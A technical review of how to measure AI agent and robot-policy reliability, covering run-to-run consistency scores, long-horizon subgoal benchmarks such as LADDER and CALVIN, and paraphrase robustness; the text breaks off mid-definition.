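*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated runs may also share conditions that nobody recorded. Suppose a robot always succeeds on bright days and succeeds 80% of the time on dull ones, and the two are equally common. Its average success rate is 90%, but its chance of eight successes in eight runs on one randomly chosen day is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. A tester who ran all the trials on a bright day would report 100%.

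*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the estimator assumes earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. Software can restore a database exactly, but a robot may have loosened the stove knob or run down its battery in an earlier attempt. Testers should therefore record the order of the runs and check whether the success rate rises or falls over the session.

### The Princeton reliability study

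Pass^k covers only success and failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also measured whether agents take similar actions from run to run. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were all digital, with 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

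Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task. Four of the study's twelve scores bear directly on stability:

| Score | Calculation | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded | Each task always succeeds or always fails |
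| Action-frequency consistency | 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | Every run has the same mix of action types |
| Action-order consistency | 1 − the average edit distance between pairs of runs, as a share of the longer run's length | Every run has the same actions in the same order |
| Prompt robustness | Success on paraphrases ÷ success on the original wording, capped at 1 | Paraphrases cause no loss on average |

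The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the proportions of each action type in two runs. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. Prompt robustness is the success rate on rephrased instructions divided by the success rate on the original instructions, with an upper limit, so it can be high even when one phrasing leads to many failures. Worst-phrasing success would show those failures. Resource consistency measures how much a task's cost and time vary between runs.

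Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for all 15 agents:

| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Action-frequency consistency | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Action-order consistency | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The outcome scores are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement between runs. With five runs per task, a score of C means that two runs of the same task gave different results in 0.625 × (1 − C) of cases. This rate is 8% for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent.

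Every agent scored higher for action frequency than for action order, so they tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changed data formats, but their prompt robustness varied a lot.

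The study's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The study defines reliability as the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, where predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. The study ran reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, at their providers' default settings because users cannot set their temperature. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the settings.

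### When the outcome score misleads

An agent that fails every task on every run has p = 0, and its outcome consistency is (0 − 1)² = 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted a score separate from accuracy, but it makes the score hard to use alone. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, while another solved 66.5% and scored 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require minimum consistency scores before deployment, but an agent could meet such a minimum by failing every task on every run.

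The score is also too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails as if by coin toss should score 0. Over five runs, it gets the same result every time with probability 2/32, which scores 1. It splits four to one with probability 10/32, which scores 0.36, and three to two with probability 20/32, which scores 0.04. The average is

(2/32 × 1) + (10/32 × 0.36) + (20/32 × 0.04) = 0.20

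A coin-flipping agent averages 1/K over K runs. With five runs, a tester can correct for this by reporting (5C − 1)/4 instead of the score C, so that the coin-flipping agent averages zero. The correction lowers the highest score in the study from 0.87 to 0.84 and the lowest from 0.55 to 0.44.

These scores are not comparable with those in the study's earlier preprint. The preprint's formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored no better than one that succeeded at random. Princeton researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the problem.

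### What changes for physical tasks

To repeat the Princeton study with a real stove and drawer, a tester would have to change the method as well as the tasks. Someone has to put the objects back between runs, and small placement errors would make the robot look inconsistent. The tester can estimate this effect by moving the objects a known distance in a separate set of runs.

Digital agents also act through named commands, such as one to cancel a booking, whereas a VLA outputs a stream of small movements. The tester can label stretches of movement as steps, such as "grasp the bowl", or compare the gripper's paths directly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used dynamic time warping to compare paths in 15,000 LIBERO episodes. The median distance between two paths was 1.2 cm when both episodes succeeded and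 3.8 cm when only one did. The paths in each pair came from different policies rather than repeated runs of one policy, and the ratio between the two distances changed severalfold depending on how Lin and colleagues represented the paths. A tester could apply the same measure to repeated runs, but would have to choose the representation in advance.

Time, energy and contact force would matter more than the cost of tokens in a score for resource consistency. The tester would also have to record damage, such as a broken wine bottle, separately from success and failure.

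### Comparing the steps of two plans

Once each run is recorded as a list of named steps, the tester can calculate the edit distance between two runs, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot to put the bowl in the drawer and turn on the stove, and its planner produces a different plan on each of four runs.

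| Run | Steps | Edits from run 1 | Action-order score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open drawer, pick up bowl, put bowl in drawer, close drawer, turn stove knob | – | – | Success |
| 2 | Turn stove knob, open drawer, pick up bowl, put bowl in drawer, close drawer | 2 | 0.6 | Success |
| 3 | Pick up bowl, open drawer, put bowl in drawer, close drawer, turn stove knob | 2 | 0.6 | Failure, because the gripper is full when the robot has to open the drawer |
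| 4 | Open drawer, pick up bowl, put bowl in drawer, close drawer, turn oven knob | 1 | 0.8 | Failure, because the oven is on instead of the stove |

Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two edits: deleting the last step and inserting it at the beginning. The list has five steps, so the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Run 3 gets the same score even though it fails, and run 4 looks the most similar to run 1 even though the robot turns on the wrong appliance. Runs 1, 2 and 3 have the same mix of actions, so action-frequency consistency cannot distinguish them.

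The difference between runs 1 and 2 should not count as instability, because the stove and the drawer don't affect each other and the user didn't specify an order. A tester can allow for this by listing which steps must come before others. Here, the four drawer steps have a fixed order, and the robot can turn the knob at any point. Before calculating the distance, the software moves the knob step to the end of every plan. Runs 1 and 2 then match exactly, while run 3 still differs.

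Someone has to decide which orders of actions are harmless in each setting. If there is a cloth beside the burner, for example, the robot should turn on the stove last. An unpredictable order also makes it harder for a person to work safely next to the robot or to check its records afterwards. Where varied approaches are useful, Rabanser and colleagues let testers leave action consistency out of the overall score.

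Comparing only step names can also miss real differences. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that called the same tools in the same order but with different values. For a robot, "turn stove knob" could mean low heat in one run and full heat in the next, so the comparison should include the values, with a tolerance for small differences.

### Repeated tests of car assistants and robot planners

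Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested assistants that control a simulated car's navigation, lights, windows and climate. Another language model played the driver. The assistant had 58 software tools and 19 rules to follow. Some tasks were ordinary requests, some were impossible because a tool or some data was missing, and some were ambiguous. Each model attempted each task three times. The results below are for the model with the best overall pass^3 and for GPT-5:

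| Task type | Claude Opus 4.6, at least one success (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, three successes (%) | GPT-5, at least one success (%) | GPT-5, three successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (100 tasks) | 93 | 80 | 88 | 66 |
| Impossible (90 tasks) | 71 | 48 | 82 | 60 |
| Ambiguous (50 tasks) | 68 | 46 | 68 | 36 |

Of the 50 ambiguous tasks, GPT-5 always solved 18, never solved 16 and sometimes solved the other 16. Averaged over the three task types, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 58% of tasks. Rule-following also varied between runs. For example, GPT-5 checked the weather before opening the sunroof in only some runs, although the rules required it.

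Some of this variation came from outside the assistants. Kirmayr and colleagues examined GPT-5's failures over five runs and found that mistakes by the simulated driver alone had lowered the model's pass^5 by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task type. The providers also fixed the temperature at 1 for Claude and GPT-5 in the mode used.

CAR-bench sensibly allows the correct actions in any order. After each of the assistant's turns, the software checks whether the car is in a state that those actions could produce. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the assistant corrects it, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver. The same rule would suit most robots.

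In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) ran each of ten ALFWorld household tasks ten times from the same starting state. ALFWorld describes a home in text, and the planner replies with commands such as "open" and "take", so the test involves no arm movements. They compared ReAct, in which a language model chooses every step, with their own system, SCLPlan. SCLPlan adds a conventional planning program that checks each step and takes over when it can find a complete solution. They calculated the mean and standard deviation for each task and averaged these over the ten tasks.

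| Language model | Planner | Success (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Steps | Standard deviation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | ReAct | 3 | 5 | 27.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3B | SCLPlan | 32 | 32 | 25.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 60 | 31 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | SCLPlan | 100 | 0 | 11.1 | 4.5 |

Llama 3B with ReAct looks highly repeatable because it almost always fails. SCLPlan made Llama 3B more useful but less repeatable, which Byrd and colleagues consider worthwhile. With GPT-4o, SCLPlan succeeded every time, but the number of steps varied by about 40% of its average. Someone scheduling the robot's work or charging would notice this variation, but a success rate would not show it.

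Byrd and colleagues also used the planners to control Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. SCLPlan completed all ten tasks and ReAct completed five. But they list only one result for each task and planner, so this test doesn't measure repeatability. ReAct completed three tasks that an intermediate version, with the step checks added, did not, but with one run each, chance could explain the difference.

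The closest evidence from real users comes from *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), in which 35 people typed instructions for a two-armed robot to set a table, prepare a snack or clear up. GPT-5.1 turned each request into a plan, which the user could watch in simulation before running it on the robot. Six participants reported that similar prompts had produced different plans. One could not understand why two attempts had failed "despite giving the same prompts" as in a successful attempt.

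In some cases, Schroder and colleagues traced the failure to a change in the order of the steps, which left an arm in a position from which it could not reach its next target. Reordering steps can therefore affect whether the arm succeeds even when the two orders are equivalent in words, so a tester should run an alternative order in simulation before treating it as equivalent.

However, the study was not designed to measure consistency. The prompts were often similar rather than identical, and each participant used a different version of the interface in each of three trials. The complaints therefore mix prompt sensitivity with run-to-run variation. Since the software recorded every prompt, the researchers could separate the two by submitting each prompt several times with the same saved scene.

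### Measuring divergence from a given state

The scores so far compare whole runs, so they don't show at which point a robot becomes unpredictable. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a score for each state that an agent reaches during a task. They imagine two independent runs that both continue from state s. At every later step t, a language model compares the two actions, aₜ and aₜ′, and assigns a disagreement d of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The score is the expected total:

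U(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, aₜ′)]

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later disagreements less weight. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the two runs agree at the first step (score 0), contradict each other at the second (score 1) and have an unclear relationship at the third (score 0.5). Their total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 1.31. U(s) is the average of these totals over many pairs of runs. If U is high just after the robot opens the drawer and low once the bowl is inside, the developer knows to examine the steps between those two points.

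Running many pairs from every state would take too long, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate U from the record of the episode so far. They then used low divergence as a reward when fine-tuning language models. Variation in task progress between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%, and average final progress rose in all eight. The main tests ran only eight tasks per benchmark, eight times each.

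In the remaining combination, variation rose by 14%, partly because training made the model fail more often on one task. Like outcome consistency, U does not distinguish steady success from steady failure, so a developer who trains a robot to reduce U also needs to check that the robot still does the task.

The score also handles reordering badly. It compares each action only with the action at the same step in the other run, so runs 1 and 2 in the drawer example would differ at all five steps. A version for robots would need to recognise independent steps, and its record of the state would have to include object positions as well as text. In a simulator, a tester could save the state with the bowl in the open drawer and start as many runs from there as needed, but on a physical robot someone would have to recreate that state by hand for every run.

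## Testing success over long task sequences

A robot that clears a table has to succeed at many steps in a row, and each step starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind. Repeating a short task doesn't test this, because the tester restores the scene before every attempt. Researchers have therefore built several kinds of long test, which differ in who keeps track of the steps and whether the robot has practised the whole sequence.

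### How researchers stage long tasks

In CALVIN, the simulator gives each of the five instructions in a chain only after the robot has completed the one before. Mees and colleagues built 1,000 such chains from 34 tasks, leaving out impossible and circular ones. The usual score is the average number of tasks completed before the first failure, which equals the sum of the shares of chains that reach each length:

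average completed length = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + … + P(all 5)

The best CALVIN baseline in 2021 completed the first task in 48.9% of chains, the first two in 12.9% and all five in 0.08%, for an average of 0.65 tasks per chain. *GR-2* (2024) reports an average of 4.64. *Chain of World* (2026) reports 4.47, or 4.21 when the test environment was absent from training. CALVIN therefore now leaves little room for improvement.

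The average also doesn't show where in a chain failures occur. Two robots could both average 4.0 if one always completes four of the five tasks, while the other completes all five in 80% of chains and none in the rest.

CALVIN tests whether a skill still works from the state that earlier skills have left. It doesn't test planning or memory, because the robot never has to work out what comes next or whether it has finished. *Long-VLA* (2025) extends the chains to ten tasks in a benchmark called L-CALVIN. The paper reports that an older model, GR-1, completed the first task in 92% of chains and all ten in 29%, for an average of 5.68 tasks per chain. The paper's own model averaged 8.24.

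LIBERO-Long gives one instruction for the whole task, such as putting two objects in a basket. But its ten tasks are short, at about 253 control steps each, and developers normally train on demonstrations of each complete task. A high score can therefore mean the robot has only learned ten routines. For example, OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success rate on LIBERO-Long when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction.

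Household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K are far longer, because the robot has to drive around a simulated home as well as handle objects. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Foresight* that successful episodes on four of these tasks averaged 8,557 steps. They warn that small deviations can accumulate over such a task and become irreversible only later. In *MobiAgent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a planner that directs shared skills with a winning competition entry that used a separate VLA for each task. The planner succeeded in 65.0% of attempts and the VLAs in 42.5%. Most of the difference came from fetching a beer, where the planner succeeded in 60% of attempts and the VLA in 10%.

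These household tasks are realistic, but they can't show how length itself affects success. Fetching a beer differs from switching on a radio in its objects, distances and movements as well as its number of steps. To isolate length, a tester needs tasks that differ only in their number of subgoals.

### LADDER: adding subgoals to the same task

*LADDER* (2026), a paper and benchmark released in October, tests success over long task sequences using 145 simulated tasks, each with one to ten subgoals. A subgoal is the placement of one object in one destination, so "put the carrot on the plate" has one subgoal and "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" has two. Of the 145 tasks, 138 belong to a ladder, a series of tasks in the same scene in which each longer task includes every subgoal of the shorter one.

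The tasks fall into eight categories. The simplest sends every object to a single destination. Others split the objects between destinations, move them from one container to another, or require a fixed order. The rest route an object through an intermediate stop, return an object to a place it has already left, exclude certain objects, or involve identical copies. Two of the three simulators use a WidowX arm, and the third uses a Franka arm.

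Software checks each subgoal separately. An episode succeeds only if all subgoals hold at the end and the robot has respected any ordering or exclusion constraints. The paper also reports subgoal progress, the share of subgoals complete at the end, which distinguishes a robot that placed nine out of ten objects from one that placed none.

Longer tasks add objects and need a larger container, so clutter grows with length. Scripted robots completed the task in every layout, which shows that the tasks are possible but not that they are equally hard for a learned policy. On the WidowX, the time limit grows by 20 simulated seconds per subgoal. On the Franka, the limit is the same for three subgoals as for six, so six-subgoal tasks allow half as much time per subgoal.

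Ten systems each attempted the same 2,024 episodes. Six used the same low-level policies without training them on these tasks: a model similar to π0 on the WidowX and π0.5 on the Franka. The other four called conventional movement tools or planning software and received exact depth images from the simulator. The figures below combine results from the three simulators.

| System | How it works | 1 subgoal (%) | 2 subgoals (%) | 5 subgoals (%) | 10 subgoals (%) | All tasks (%) |
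|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level policy alone | Receives the full instruction | 85.4 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Periodic trigger | A planner writes one-step commands and moves on after a fixed time | 83.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| Proprioceptive trigger | The planner moves on when the gripper releases something | 81.3 | 54.9 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Proprioceptive verifier | As above, but a vision-language model checks each step and failed steps are retried | 80.2 | 58.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
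| VoLo | Checks at fixed intervals and can rewrite the remaining plan | 79.2 | 57.6 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 25.3 |
| Privileged verifier | Receives the correct steps and reads their completion from the simulator | 80.2 | 64.7 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 29.6 |
| CaP-X | A language model writes a program that calls movement tools | 70.8 | 50.8 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
| TiPToP | Planning software works out all movements in advance | 58.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
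| PSP-Agent | A planner calls movement tools that check their own results | 80.2 | 71.5 | 27.3 | 8.1 | 40.1 |
| GPT-Policy | GPT-6 Astra chooses every tool call | 89.6 | 86.4 | 51.9 | 39.0 | 62.0 |

With the full instruction, the low-level policy's success rate fell from 85.4% on one subgoal to 26.9% on two and 0.0% on five. Adding the proprioceptive verifier, a planner with visual checks, raised success on two subgoals to 58.4%. Most of the overall gain came from splitting the instruction into one-step commands. The proprioceptive trigger, which does this without a visual check, scored 21.7%, and the check added 3.4 points.

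GPT-Policy did best in all three simulators. Its lead reflects its language model as well as its design, since it used GPT-6 Astra while the other systems that consult a hosted model used Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its model fees were also much higher, at up to $6.49 per successful episode, compared with $0.33 for PSP-Agent. The simulation pauses while a model computes, so no system lost time to slow computation.

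### Comparing long tasks with independent steps

Success would fall with length even if nothing special happened in long tasks. If each subgoal succeeds independently with probability p, the formula for pass^k applies, with n subgoals in place of k attempts:

P(n) = pⁿ

The success rate on one-subgoal tasks is an estimate of p. For the low-level policy this rate was 0.854, so it should complete 0.854⁵ = 45% of five-subgoal tasks, but it completed none of the 216 episodes. For the proprioceptive verifier, the predicted rate was 0.802⁵ = 33%, and the observed rate was 8.3%.

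| System | 2 subgoals, predicted (%) | 2 subgoals, observed (%) | 5 subgoals, predicted (%) | 5 subgoals, observed (%) | 10 subgoals, predicted (%) | 10 subgoals, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level policy alone | 73 | 26.9 | 45 | 0.0 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Proprioceptive verifier | 64 | 58.4 | 33 | 8.3 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Privileged verifier | 64 | 64.7 | 33 | 11.1 | 11 | 2.9 |
| GPT-Policy | 80 | 86.4 | 58 | 51.9 | 33 | 39.0 |

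GPT-Policy stays close to the prediction up to ten subgoals, so most of its decline with length is what one-step errors alone would produce. The low-level policy falls far below the prediction as soon as a second object appears. The two verifiers match the prediction fairly well at two subgoals but fall below it on longer tasks.

Part of the gap could come from the mix of tasks. All eight one-subgoal tasks involve putting one object in one place, but only four of the 13 five-subgoal tasks have a single destination for every object. The mix also affects the Franka results, where the low-level policy completed no five-subgoal episodes but five of the 48 six-subgoal episodes. The six-subgoal set includes a task of putting six items in one bin, and the five-subgoal set has no similar task. The published totals imply that at least four of the five successes came from the bin task.

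However, the mix can't explain the low-level policy's collapse. The policy failed every five-subgoal episode, including 64 with a single destination, where the formula predicts about 29 successes. The proprioceptive verifier's result is less clear. All 18 of its five-subgoal successes came from one WidowX simulator, SimplerEnv-Long. Its one-subgoal success rate there was 89.6%, which predicts a five-subgoal rate of 58%. Even if all 18 successes came from the 48 single-destination episodes there, its success rate on those episodes would be only 38%.

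The estimate of p is also weak because it covers few objects. In SimplerEnv-Long, the one-subgoal tasks use only a carrot and a spoon, while most longer ones add eggplants. If the arm handles eggplants badly, the formula will predict too high a success rate. A tester could find out by running a one-subgoal task with each object, starting from the same scene.

Unmeasured differences between scenes would normally raise the success rate on long sequences above pⁿ because, as with pass^k, an agent that is reliable in some scenes and poor in others completes long sequences more often than its average suggests. A result far below pⁿ therefore suggests that some steps are harder or that steps interfere with each other.

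In the CALVIN results that *Long-VLA* gives for a policy called MDT, 93.3% of chains passed the first task and 51.1% passed all five. Dividing each task's pass rate by the previous task's gives the chance of completing a task after reaching it, which falls from 93% for the first task to 84% for the fifth. Later tasks in a chain may be harder, since a robot can place a block only after picking one up. But the researchers also found that success was lower when they ran the same tasks in sequence than when they ran them separately, which is direct evidence of interference.

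The researchers also tested this on a real arm. After the robot had completed one or two steps, they moved the next object, changed the lighting and added distracting items. The base policy's success rate on the next step fell by about 50%, while their own model still succeeded about 80% of the time.

### Wording, memory, planning and physical execution

A long task can fail for several reasons, and an overall success rate doesn't distinguish them. To help separate them, the tester can replace one part of the system with something known to be correct and measure how much the success rate improves.

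| Type of failure | Example | Replacement that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The robot can't interpret "everything except the eggplant" | Familiar one-step commands for the same actions |
| Memory | It moves on too early or repeats a finished step | A true record of what is complete |
| Planning | It leaves out a step or puts steps in an impossible order | The correct list of steps |
| Physical execution | It misses the object or knocks over one it has already placed | A clean starting state for each step |

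Wording strongly affects the low-level policy. On the exclusion tasks in *LADDER*, it succeeded in 0.6% of episodes with the full instruction and 39.9% when a planner turned the instruction into plain commands, with no visual checks. The plain commands also relieve the policy of tracking several steps, so wording may not account for the whole gain. On tasks with identical objects, such as "put both oranges in the bin", the same change made almost no difference (29.7% and 31.2%).

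Planning was seldom a problem, but keeping track of progress was harder. In an offline test, language models received the first image and instruction of each task and had to list the required placements. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the right list for 93.1% of the 145 tasks. The best model at tracking progress, again Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged the status of every subgoal correctly in 70.8% of 562 images from partly completed episodes.

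GPT-6 Astra scored only 53.2% on that test, although it powers the most successful system. The test marks a whole image wrong if any answer about a subgoal is wrong, whereas GPT-Policy only has to choose a sensible next action. On the more relevant question of what to do next, Astra scored highest, at 85.4%.

For the planners without visual checks, the most common failure was moving on before a step was complete and never returning to it. Planners with the periodic trigger lost about 43% of all subgoals this way, and those with the proprioceptive trigger lost 33%. Visual checks reduced the figure to 3.4%, although vision-language models often misjudge whether a step is complete. But the robot then spent its time retrying early steps and never reached about 22% of subgoals, so overall success rose by only 3.4 points. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a failure category how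 much fixing it would raise overall success.

More time would probably not have helped much. With the proprioceptive verifier, 42.1% of all subgoals were complete halfway through the time limit and 49.5% by the end. Half of all failed episodes made no further progress after the first 28% of the allotted time, and videos show the arm moving aimlessly as it tried to reach the object.

Counting completed subgoals can also miss failures. In 2.5% of failed episodes, the robot completed every subgoal but broke a rule about order or exclusion. On tasks with a required order, such episodes made up 32.3% of failures.

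*LADDER* concludes that physical execution is the main bottleneck. The best evidence is that the privileged verifier succeeds in only 29.6% of episodes, even though it always has the correct steps and an accurate record of which are complete. This shows that perfect planning and tracking are not enough with these policies. But when a step fails, the privileged verifier mostly repeats the same command, so its success rate doesn't show what better coordination could achieve.

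Another experiment suggests that improving the code that coordinates a VLA could raise its success rate on long tasks. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHVLA*, had language-model agents revise this code while keeping each VLA unchanged. The code determines which images and history the VLA receives, when to start the next step and how to correct mistakes. On the harder of two sets of long manipulation tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 6.7% of test episodes alone, 10.0% with the initial code and 38.3% with the revised code. These results are for 40 tasks that were not among the ten the agents had practised on. Some failures that look physical may therefore occur because the coordinating code gives the VLA the wrong command or an outdated image.

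### Results on physical robots

*LADDER* also tested three of the systems on real arms, with 12 episodes per task and system.

| Robot and tasks | Low-level policy alone (%) | Proprioceptive verifier (%) | PSP-Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, 1 subgoal | 66.7 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| WidowX, 2–3 subgoals | 1.2 | 31.0 | 76.2 |
| Franka, 2–5 subgoals | 5.6 | 58.3 | 75.0 |

The systems rank in the same order as in simulation, and the low-level policy collapses in the same way. On the WidowX, it completed one episode in 84. If its steps had been independent, it would have completed 44% of two-subgoal tasks and 30% of three-subgoal tasks.

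These tests are better evidence for the ranking than for any particular success rate. PSP-Agent was tested a month after the other systems, and on the only five-subgoal task it had twice as much time per subgoal. The researchers ran that task twice with PSP-Agent, recorded no reason for the repeat, and left out the first run, in which all 12 episodes failed. In the run they counted, three episodes succeeded. Using the first run instead would lower PSP-Agent's Franka result from 75% to 67%, still above the proprioceptive verifier's. Nobody ran GPT-Policy on the real arms or tested those arms on tasks with more than five subgoals.

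### Has anyone varied wording and length together?

None of these studies measures how the effect of rewording changes as a task grows longer. CALVIN uses unfamiliar wordings throughout, so there is no standard wording to compare them with. Paraphrase tests on LIBERO-Long can be compared with those on shorter LIBERO suites, but the suites also differ in scenes and tasks.

*CoBoVLA* comes closest to testing rephrased instructions and long tasks together. The model first converts an instruction into a short code for each step, so before the arm moves, a tester can check whether the model understood. Its developers combined pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks into 16 two-step tasks and ran 160 episodes. For half of the episodes, a language model wrote one sentence covering both steps, and for the rest, the developers joined two LIBERO-Para paraphrases. One instruction named the second step first, telling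 the robot to put the bowl on the stove after opening the cupboard's middle compartment.

The model identified both steps in the right order for 90% of the first kind of sentence and 82.5% of the second. It completed both steps in 78 episodes, or 48.8%. The other 82 failed for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Misread the instruction | 18 |
| Did not achieve the first step | 11 |
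| Switched to the second step too early | 5 |
| Undid the first step during the second | 22 |
| Did not achieve the second step, with the first intact | 26 |

Misreading caused a minority of the failures. When the model had read the sentence correctly, it succeeded in only 74 of 138 episodes (54%). Its success rate on single tasks was 91.4%, so the expected rate for two independent steps would be about 84%. Much of the shortfall came from two tasks in which the robot had to open a drawer and then move a bowl or bottle. It opened the drawer in all 20 episodes, closed it again in 18 while reaching for the object, and never completed either task. When the second step was turning on the stove, it succeeded in eight of ten episodes.

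However, the experiment includes no two-step instructions in standard wording and tests only one length beyond single tasks. It separates the causes of failure well but can't show whether rewording does more harm in longer tasks. *NS-VLA* (2026) compares an original and a reworded instruction for the same multi-step task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The model succeeded with both from the same starting state, taking 211 steps with the original and 347 with the paraphrase. This is a single example, so the difference could be due to chance.

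LADDER happens to contain a very small version of the missing experiment. At four, five and six subgoals, one of its scenes has two instructions that differ only in the order they name two objects. But the paper does not report results for individual tasks, and eight episodes per instruction would be enough to detect only a very large difference.

### A crossed experiment

A proper test would give the robot every type of wording at every task length, from the same starting layouts. A tester could use tasks with one, two, three and five subgoals from six of LADDER's ladders. Each task would have its original instruction and four paraphrases: one that renames the objects, one that changes the verbs, one that restructures the sentence and one written by a person. With 20 layouts for each combination, this comes to 6 × 4 × 5 × 20 = 2,400 episodes per system, slightly more than LADDER used.

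The tester shouldn't compare the drops in percentage points. Suppose rewording lowers the success of every step from 90% to 80%. A one-subgoal task loses 10 points, but a five-subgoal task falls from 0.9⁵ = 59% to 0.8⁵ = 33%, a loss of 26 points. Rewording would seem to do more damage in long tasks even though its effect on each step is the same. A better measure is the difference between logarithms,

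D(n) = ln S(n, original) − ln S(n, paraphrase)

where S(n, w) is the success rate with n subgoals and wording w. If rewording makes every step harder by the same factor, D(n) will equal n × D(1). If the only risk is that a planner misreads the instruction once at the start, D(n) will stay near D(1) at every length. A value well above n × D(1) would mean that rewording and length make each other worse, for example because an odd phrase leads the robot to leave objects where they obstruct later steps.

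Longer tasks usually need longer sentences, and a VLA may fail because the sentence is unfamiliar rather than because there is more to do. Two further conditions would separate these explanations:

- **Long sentence, little work:** The robot receives the full five-object instruction, but four of the objects are already in place.
- **Short sentence, much work:** The robot receives an instruction such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", which has the same words however many objects are on the table. LADDER already includes such tasks with two to six subgoals.

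The tester should also run each sequence as separate one-step commands with the same reworded nouns and verbs. If rewording causes extra failures only when the robot receives the whole instruction at once, the problem lies in interpreting or remembering that instruction.

Task lengths have to suit the system being tested. The low-level policy in LADDER completed none of the five-subgoal tasks, so no paraphrase could lower its score. Tasks with one to three subgoals would be more informative for that policy. GPT-Policy still succeeded in 39% of ten-subgoal episodes and could be tested over the full range. At about $4 per episode, testing it on 2,400 episodes would cost roughly $9,600 in model fees. With 120 episodes in the original wording and 480 in paraphrases at each length, the test could reliably detect a drop in success rate of about 14 percentage points per length. Detecting smaller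 effects, or differences between types of paraphrase, would require more layouts.

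## Measuring drift, recovery and rule-keeping during a long task

Success rates and subgoal counts describe how a run ended, but not when the robot first went wrong, whether it corrected itself or what danger it caused on the way. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to heat some soup and serve it in a bowl on the dining table, without ever leaving the stove on unattended. The robot takes ten steps.

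| Step | Action | Stove afterwards | Robot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places the pan of soup on the burner | Off | At the stove |
| 2 | Turns the knob, but the gripper slips | Off | At the stove |
| 3 | Turns the knob | On | At the stove |
| 4 | Stirs the soup until it is hot | On | At the stove |
| 5 | Picks up a bowl from beside the stove | On | At the stove |
| 6 | Carries the bowl to the dining table | On | In the dining room |
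| 7 | Goes back to the stove | On | At the stove |
| 8 | Turns the knob | Off | At the stove |
| 9 | Carries the pan to the dining table | Off | In the dining room |
| 10 | Pours the soup into the bowl | Off | In the dining room |

At the end, the soup is in the bowl and the stove is off, so the episode counts as a success. But the robot made an ordinary slip at step 2, which it corrected at once, and broke the rule at step 6. Most measures of the steps within a run detect only one of these errors.

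### Four scores for long digital tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) proposed four scores for how well agents keep performing as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight language models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks, all digital, fell into four length bands, from under five minutes to over two hours of estimated human work. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two control programs, one of which added a notepad for memory. This produced 23,392 completed episodes.

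The **reliability decay curve** (RDC) shows how pass^k changes with task length. For length band d, it is

RDC(d) = average pass^k over the tasks in band d

The published curves plot the success rate of single attempts instead, so they show how success falls with length but not how consistency does.

The **graceful degradation score** (GDS) gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If cᵢ is 1 for a completed subtask and 0 otherwise,

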